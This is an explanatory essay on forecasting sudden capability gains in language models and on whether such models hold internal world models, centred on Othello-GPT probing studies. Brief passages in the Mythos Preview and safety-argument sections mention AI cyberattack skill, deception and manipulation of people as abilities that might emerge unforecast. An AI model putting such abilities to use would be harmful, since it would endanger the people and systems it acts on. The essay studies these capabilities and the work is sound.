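OpenAI then tried to forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python program. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Across the smaller models, pass rates roughly followed

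$$-\operatorname{mean}(\log \text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. OpenAI extended this curve from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its forecasts before the training run ended. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the curve for one of them, where the forecast was very accurate. Most of the other groups came out almost as well, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

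The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the most likely to show an emergent ability. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. OpenAI warned that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one task, called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored lower than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

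Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, went further in measuring very low pass rates. They had a model try each question until it had succeeded $r$ times, where $r$ was as small as 1 or 2, and counted the attempts, $K$. The estimated success rate is $r/K$. They gave up after about 100,000 attempts. To forecast a larger model's success rate $p$, they extended the curve

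$$p = \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. This has the same form as the formula for exact match on a long answer. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Parameters | Attempts for two successes | Success rate ($p$) | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.01% | 9.21 |
| 1 billion | 200 | 1% | 4.61 |
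| 10 billion | – | 10% | 2.30 |
| 100 billion | – | 32% | 1.15 |

The tenfold increase from 100 million to 1 billion parameters halves $-\ln p$, and under this formula every further tenfold increase halves it again. On an ordinary test with 100 questions and one attempt at each, the average scores would be about 0, 1, 10 and 32. Repeated sampling reveals the trend while the ordinary score is still near zero, but its estimates are rough. When successes are rare and $r$ is 2, $r/K$ is on average about twice the true success rate.

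Hu and colleagues tested the method by training models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecasting the results of a model with 2.4 billion. The two HumanEval rows come from models trained on different mixtures of text. The other two tasks are working out dates and identifying films from emoji.

| Task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
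| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The near-perfect first result was probably partly luck, since the same method was off by 3% on the same test in the second series and by 19% on Emoji Movie. The first forecast also extrapolated only a short way, to a 2.4-billion-parameter model that used about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model it was based on.

The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds so often that it hides small improvements. Hu and colleagues also found that performance improved faster than the formula allows on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from the prompt. The need for several steps cannot explain this, because a task whose steps each follow the formula improves no faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms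 for the same task, and that a mechanism that is weak in small models can become dominant in large ones. In that case, a curve fitted to small models describes the wrong mechanism. They tested this idea only by checking that it fitted their curves better.

### Bringing the threshold within reach

Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance on it, as the MMLU experiments showed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecasting method. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data and recorded the training loss at which scores left chance level, $E$. They then fitted

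$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They made their forecasts from saved checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the results against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On MMLU, the method worked with models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to beat chance. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

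These are modest leads, and the standard for success was generous. Snell and colleagues accepted any forecast within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, which can mean a large error in model size. For Meta's Llama 2 models, they estimated that a loss difference of 0.15 separates 70 billion parameters from about 325 billion. This estimate comes from their forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the family would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training a much larger Llama 2 on the same data.

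### From compute to loss to score

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes another approach, which forecasts scores in two steps. It first predicts a model's loss on a task from the number of parameters and training tokens, then converts that loss into a score. The researchers fitted both steps on a "ladder" of small models and forecast the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used for the larger models. The forecasts were worse for tasks whose scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

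Predicting a score from a loss is especially difficult for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues, in their 2024 work on forecasting, give the example of a model that assigns the correct option a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

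Scaling up a model can lower its loss on the correct answer to a question while making it choose a wrong one. Suppose a small model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.01. A larger model might give them 0.04 and 0.06, because it has learned that the answer should be an Australian city. The larger model has a lower loss on "Canberra" but picks "Sydney".

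Schaeffer and colleagues studied individual questions across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC's harder science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared that answer with the other options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The Brier score does not help, because it also depends on the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not help either, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. A good forecast would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question.

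This helps explain why Lourie and colleagues found so few simple trends. On 28 of their 46 tasks, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in procedure could also change the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but not in another's, which used fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Some of the irregularity comes from the data available, as with one task that seemed to have no trend only because the models tested were too similar in loss.

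Some evidence suggests that forecasts can do better. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute when the models shared a controlled training set-up. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports training a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. Both averages are low, but errors could still be large on the few tasks where performance jumps.

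### Giving small models hints

The most direct answer to these failures comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. If small models score zero, there is no trend to extend, so the team made the test easier by adding hints. They showed models the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they blended the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Scores then rose smoothly both with the size of the hint and with training compute. In its simplest form, the relationship is

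$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 \log C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $C$ is training compute, $H$ is the size of the hint, the $\beta$s are constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula treats a larger hint as a substitute for more compute. If showing another fifth of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute, for example, researchers can use hinted scores from small models to estimate how a large model will do with no hint. The version the team used adds a floor and a ceiling.

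They tested it on Delphi, a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOPs solved 0.5% to 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. The blending method forecast that score to within 3 percentage points using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The forecast from a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error by only one point. Across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

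This is a much longer lead than Snell and colleagues achieved, and ordinary scores gave almost no sign of the ability. But the largest Delphi model already existed, so the team's forecast was retrospective, whereas OpenAI had recorded its forecasts in advance. The method also needs worked solutions, and the blending version needs a suitable stronger model. Random seeds also affected accuracy. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the team averaged over repeated training runs and 10.2 when it used the original single run at most sizes.

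### Trends among the leading models

Leading developers rarely publish the small models that these methods require, so outsiders mostly follow trends across finished models. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, the longest horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

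The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

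Even a steady trend can be hard to forecast from. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks.

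A smooth average gives little information about the abilities that make it up. If ten abilities went from 0% to 100% one after another, each in a single month, their average would rise by ten points a month. Anyone could forecast the next month's average from that curve, but not which ability would improve next.

METR's own results show how uneven progress can be. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

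Hacking is a sharper test of prediction. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they already know about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so someone relying on that trend would have expected this level of skill around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

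Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for searching. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Two abilities that an attacker needs together may therefore have advanced by quite different amounts.

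The difference also appears within tests of cyberattack skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed one simulation that no other model had completed. An attempt counts as complete only if every step succeeds, so this result does not show that the underlying skills improved suddenly.

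Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend depends partly on what the trend should include. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's general progress was about what one would expect given its larger size and the time elapsed, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break from the trend. On this view, a model can be on trend and still cross a threshold that matters for security.

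### The safety argument

Ganguli and colleagues give mostly harmless examples of sudden abilities, but they warn that harmful abilities could appear in large models without showing up in smaller ones. A developer might then train and release such a model before anyone had prepared for it. Snell and colleagues give deception, biological threats and malicious software as examples of dangerous abilities, and point out that policymakers need time to plan.

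Developers can still discover an ability before release if they failed to forecast it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what it found when it tested the trained model. But testing a finished model gives much less warning than a forecast would, and someone could steal or misuse the model before the tests are complete.

One reply, from Schaeffer, is that better measurement would remove the surprise, and later work has strengthened this case. With repeated sampling or hints, researchers can use models that score close to zero to help predict how larger models will perform. Someone who had applied the hint method to Delphi would have expected the largest model to solve about a quarter of the GSM8K problems.

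That reply works only for abilities that somebody is measuring. If a model family's skill at manipulating people rose smoothly over five generations but nobody tested it until the fifth, the result would still be a surprise. Ganguli and colleagues similarly say that the tasks researchers usually measure are not the only important ones. To show how a harmful use could go unnoticed, they asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using records from a county in Florida. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and developers would not normally test for it.

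The safety argument therefore depends on how well researchers can guess which abilities to measure and whether they can measure them early enough, not on whether abilities really jump. Measuring some dangerous abilities early will be difficult even with the new methods, because hints require worked solutions, fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and repeated sampling requires a safe way to check thousands of answers. For instance, a laboratory could not safely make and test thousands of proposed pathogens.

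Cost is another obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, 100,000 attempts, the limit Hu and colleagues used for a single question, would cost $300 million to $500 million. Smaller models are cheaper to run but may need more attempts to succeed once.

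## What counts as a world model

The dispute over whether language models develop world models matters most for cases unlike those in a test, because memorized answers can fail in those cases while an accurate representation of the subject would not.

The two sides often mean different things by the term. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. Researchers use the term for systems that plan by predicting the results of actions, programs that generate realistic video, and simulators for medicine and climate science. In the debate about language models, it usually means an internal representation of a domain's state or workings that the system uses to produce its outputs.

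### Different ways to get the same answer

Suppose several programs read the moves of an unfinished game of tic-tac-toe and suggest the next one. They might give the same answers most of the time but work in very different ways.

| What the program contains | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A table of memorised continuations | Every sequence of moves, with a reply to each | Any sequence missing from the table |
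| A collection of local rules | "If the game opens in a corner, reply in the centre" | Games where no rule applies or two rules conflict |
| A record of facts | "Three in a row wins" | Questions about the game in progress |
| A representation of the current state | Which squares hold X, O or nothing | Questions about what a move would lead to |
| A simulator | A procedure that turns a board and a move into the next board | Games with different rules |

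Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a table could list every possible sequence of moves. There are 549,946 sequences, counting unfinished games, but they lead to only 5,478 different boards, so a program that represents the board can use one entry for many sequences. A complete table for chess would be impossibly large.

Real networks may mix these methods, using a partial world model for some cases and local rules for the rest. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models are more likely to learn "bags of heuristics" than a model of the world.

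### States, changes and planning

Representing a situation is different from representing how it changes. In *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas uses a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. A representation of the current state would include the fact that Jack has a top. Predicting what he would do with a second one also requires representing how people react to presents.

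In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a component that predicts how actions change the state, together with one that predicts rewards. A robot's planning software can use these components to simulate several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. Engineers build them deliberately, so they know where the world model is, whereas researchers studying a language model first have to find out whether it has one.

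A definition of a world model in terms of states and actions can easily become trivial. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits one such definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. A program that picked tokens at random would also fit this definition.

### An exact definition

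Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. It covers only representations of states, not of how actions change them. Their example is a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The network receives a camera image of the living room and sends commands to the motors. The possible world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if, for every state $w$ of the room,

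$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

On the left, $\varphi$ gives the robot's actual position in the room. On the right, $\alpha$ produces the camera image, $f_1$ is the first part of the network's calculation, and $g$ computes the position from the resulting activations. In practice, the two sides only have to agree approximately.

Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must be simple. Researchers usually require $g$ to be linear, which means it can only add up activations with fixed weights. Otherwise $g$ could contain an image-recognition program of its own, and its success would reveal little about the network.

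The world model must also be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. A tic-tac-toe board fails this condition. Pieces never move, so a square holds an X if it appears among the odd-numbered moves, and a weighted sum over the list of moves gives the whole board. Othello is a better test because later moves flip earlier pieces. Ordinary text can fail too, since simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of relationships such as that between a country and its capital.

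The condition can rule out even results that look impressive. A swinging pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity. Five successive measurements of position are generally enough to reconstruct both, by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens. If a network receives those measurements, finding the pendulum's full state inside it does not show that the network did anything difficult.

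A third condition excludes world models that the task itself requires. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent the reviewer's opinion. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. This sense of the word is unrelated to model size or sudden improvement.

Finally, a world model is "causal" if it affects what the network does. One network, trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, had a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value. The neuron did not determine every character, so it was only a partial model of what the network was doing. Li and colleagues expect complete models only in networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as modular addition.

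A world model can also be local, working for some inputs but not others. For example, researchers found representations of a changing situation in a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a restricted setting, but had no evidence that these representations mattered for other text. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems.

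The result of these checks depends on which functions count as simple. In the review example, $g$ looks at one neuron, so the matching function on the input might be limited to one character, which cannot reveal the reviewer's opinion. A function that added up weights for words such as "awful" and "excellent" could infer much of that opinion from the text alone, and the neuron would then look less impressive.

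### Probes, interventions and unfamiliar cases

To look for a board inside a network, researchers can train a probe to predict the correct board from the network's activations, then test it on new games. The new games are essential because a linear probe could succeed on its training games even if the network were only a lookup table with a separate unit for every sequence of moves. The probe would just learn which board went with each unit, and it would fail on sequences left out of its training.

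A powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. Suppose a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy. That result is weak evidence about the network if the same type of probe can also learn a random label for every word with 95% accuracy, but much stronger evidence if it gets only 60% on the random labels. Li and colleagues suggest running the probe on a network with random parameters as another control.

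Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the network does not use, like the intermediate result that Naidu and colleagues erased without effect. Researchers therefore also intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) did this with spatial relations such as "above" and "below". They looked for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to each relation, pushed the activations along it, and checked whether the model's output shifted to match.

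An intervention needs controls as well, because any large enough change to the model's activations will disturb the output. A failed intervention is hard to interpret. Language models can store the same information in several layers, so changing one layer may have no effect even if the model uses that information.

Researchers can look for a world model without access to the network's internals by testing it on unfamiliar cases. According to Quanta Magazine, a model trained on routes through Manhattan gave almost perfect directions, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, which suggests it had no consistent street map. Behaviour alone is not conclusive, because a model may handle new cases with a large collection of local rules, or may have an accurate map but fail because it plans badly.

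### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no system trained only on text can learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

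The octopus can handle small talk. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because it has seen such replies before. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what any of her words refer to. Bender and Koller think that more messages would not solve the problem, because people constantly have new things to communicate.

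Bender and Koller also predicted that no pure language model could solve the problem "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 had continued with answers that included seven, six and ten. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, disproved this the same year with a perfect score on two-digit addition.

The in-principle argument is harder to refute. Bender and Koller acknowledge that a system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them if it translated excellently, but they add that their argument would then imply that translation does not require understanding. If every success can be reclassified in this way, no test of behaviour can show that a model has learned meaning. The argument does not apply to systems trained on more than text, and developers now also train many leading models on images and human feedback.

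A system can have a world model without grasping meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. The octopus in their thought experiment might learn, by predicting messages, that ropes bend and that coconuts fall when dropped. It could represent these relations accurately even though it could not identify a coconut. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the octopus has a world model if its internal states correspond to the islands and affect its replies.

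*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) does conflict with that possibility. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of text according to how often they go together, without any reference to meaning, and says that the resulting text is not grounded in "any model of the world". An experiment could refute this by finding a world model that a language model uses when writing. The paper's main reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a better argument against communicative intent than against a world model, since a system can represent a chessboard without intending to tell anyone about it.

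### LeCun's objections

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", as *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* reports. In their view, much of what people know about the world is not in language. LeCun instead favours systems that use an explicit world model to plan.

The general claim is hard to test because "human intelligence" covers so much, but some narrower versions make specific predictions. For example, if text lacks the information needed to predict how objects move, text-only models should keep failing at new physical problems, however much text they are trained on.

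LeCun has also argued in talks that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time, so long answers almost always go off course. His argument assumes a constant chance of an irreversible mistake at each token, much like the constant failure rate that Ord suggested for AI agents and later withdrew. The evidence is against LeCun's prediction as a general rule, partly because reasoning models can notice and correct their mistakes.

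### Why compression might require a world model

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text must learn about the world that produced it. His argument rests on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, software can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file.

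A short description of what produced the text often compresses it better than a list of its patterns. For example, there are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. A model needs many parameters to memorise them all, but far fewer to learn how to add and carry. The networks that switched from memorised sums to a general rule during grokking show that training can find the more compact solution.

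However, the argument shows only that a world model would be useful, not that training will produce one. A few local rules may provide most of the benefit with fewer parameters. Text also contains mistakes, lies and fiction, which a good predictor has to model along with the facts.

No negative result can refute the broadest form of the argument, because a defender can always say that the model needs more training. A more specific prediction is that similar models should represent the world more accurately as their loss falls. Researchers could refute this by finding that loss keeps falling while the representations stop improving.

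### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot has a button that works 35% of the time. Before pressing it 20 times, the robot must flip either the left switch, to bet that the button will work at most $k$ times, or the right switch, to bet that it will work more than $k$ times. A perfect agent flips the right switch when $k$ is 6 or less and the left one when $k$ is 7 or more. Someone who knows only where the choice changes can infer that the button works about a third of the time.

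An imperfect agent gives a less exact estimate. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of steps in a goal. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. For the faulty button and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.075 with goals of 101 steps and 0.024 with goals of 1,001. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

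The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, where the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered an accurate model on average from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state. But this version still defines goals by the true state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world.

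"Contain" also has a weak sense here. The theorem shows that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, not that the agent represents them in a simple form or uses them to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in this sense. Li and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires a simple way to read the model off the network's internal state.

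The theorem does not directly cover a model trained only to predict text. During that training, the model pursues no goals, and its predictions do not affect which token comes next. The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also fails if the state is the text so far, because adding tokens can never bring back an earlier, shorter text.

Experiments can't refute a valid theorem, but they can test whether it applies to a particular system. An AI agent built on a language model pursues goals, so researchers could put one in a small simulated environment, offer it the same kinds of bets, and compare the probabilities implied by its choices with the true probabilities.

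## Models trained on games, routes and orbits

Nobody has a complete description of the world to compare with what a language model represents. Researchers have therefore trained small models on closed domains, such as a board game or a street network, where a short program can compute the true state after every token. They can generate millions of examples, choose what to leave out of the training data, and build situations that never occur in it. But findings about a board game may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

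### A board inside Othello-GPT

In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. It usually predicted legal moves, which suggested that it was tracking the board, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside the network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for one in a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise.

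Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Each game is a list of the squares played, and the vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The researchers did not give the network the rules, a board or any information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

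The first version's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

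They then trained probes to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the control. Its activations carry some information about which squares the players have used, but the nonlinear probe could not recover the rest of the board from them. The probe's success on the trained networks therefore depends on something they learned.

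Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this board. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, and let the network finish its calculation. Editing one layer was not enough because the next layer tended to restore the original disc from the list of moves, so they repeated the edit at five successive layers. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed.

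Across 1,000 edited boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without changes to its activations. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no remembered sequence of moves could lead to those boards. It shows that the network picks its moves from a representation of the board, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later called a causal world model.

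### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had done poorly, and a nonlinear probe's success is weaker evidence because the probe can compute some of the answer itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done poorly because their labels marked discs as black or white, while the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

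Labeling squares "black", "white" and "empty" gives the same information as labeling them "mine", "yours" and "empty", but a black disc counts as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. A linear probe cannot reverse the labels on every other move. In the new measurements, linear probes got at most 75% of squares right with the color labels and up to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours".

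Editing the model's representation of the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed an opponent's disc to the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped.

A high score is less impressive if most of the answer can be read directly from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore measured how much of the board can be predicted by ignoring flips and leaving every disc its starting colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of what this method missed. The result meets the condition that a learned world model must go beyond what an equally simple function could compute from the input.

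A probe of this kind has a separate direction for each combination of square and label, 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that these directions share a structure in which squares and colours are separate concepts, which is closer to how a person would describe a board than a list of 192 unrelated facts.

### One procedure or many small rules?

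Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It cannot update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because a network of this design would need about one layer per move, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, concludes that the network works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule might be that if the latest move was in the corner and the opponent holds the next square along, that square has probably just flipped. The analysis could not rule out that the network also contains a single general procedure. One commenter on the post argued that a large set of local rules may be close to the best method available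 to a network of this design.

The network also seems to use shortcuts that bypass its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a cruder rule may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both methods.

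The editing experiments show that the network represents the board and uses that representation. The local rules, which people sometimes cite as evidence against a world model, describe how the network computes it. The network meets a definition based on states, like that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, whether it uses local rules or a general procedure. The difference would matter in rare positions where no rule applies or several conflict, because a general procedure would still work there.

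According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the Othello board even in a model with one layer and one attention head, and the representation was stronger in deeper models. This fits the idea that these models apply many rules in parallel, since a single layer cannot carry out a long sequence of steps.

None of this shows whether the network represents the rules of Othello as well as the board. Two projects address that question more directly. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) looks for signs in Othello-GPT's activations that a move has broken the rules, and *MetaOthello* (2026) provides networks trained on games with more than one set of rules. If such a network used the same internal representation of the board for every version of the game, that would be evidence that it represents the board separately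 from the rules.

### Other designs and chess

Othello-GPT is one small network, so the board representation found in it could be a result of its particular design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help much and often made results worse. GPT-2's error rate on championship games was 5.6% when trained from scratch and 13.6% when first pretrained on English.

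Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were very similar to the second model's, with up to 99% accuracy even without matched examples to learn from. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. The similarity is good evidence that different designs learn the same thing, but it could also arise because the models have all learned which moves are common. The editing experiments are more direct evidence of a board.

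The models did much worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Models trained from scratch made errors 3% to 6% of the time on random games and 22% to 28% on championship games. If each move had the same independent chance of being illegal, the error rate for two moves would be only about twice the rate for one. Any legal moves counted as correct, so a lack of strategy does not explain these errors.

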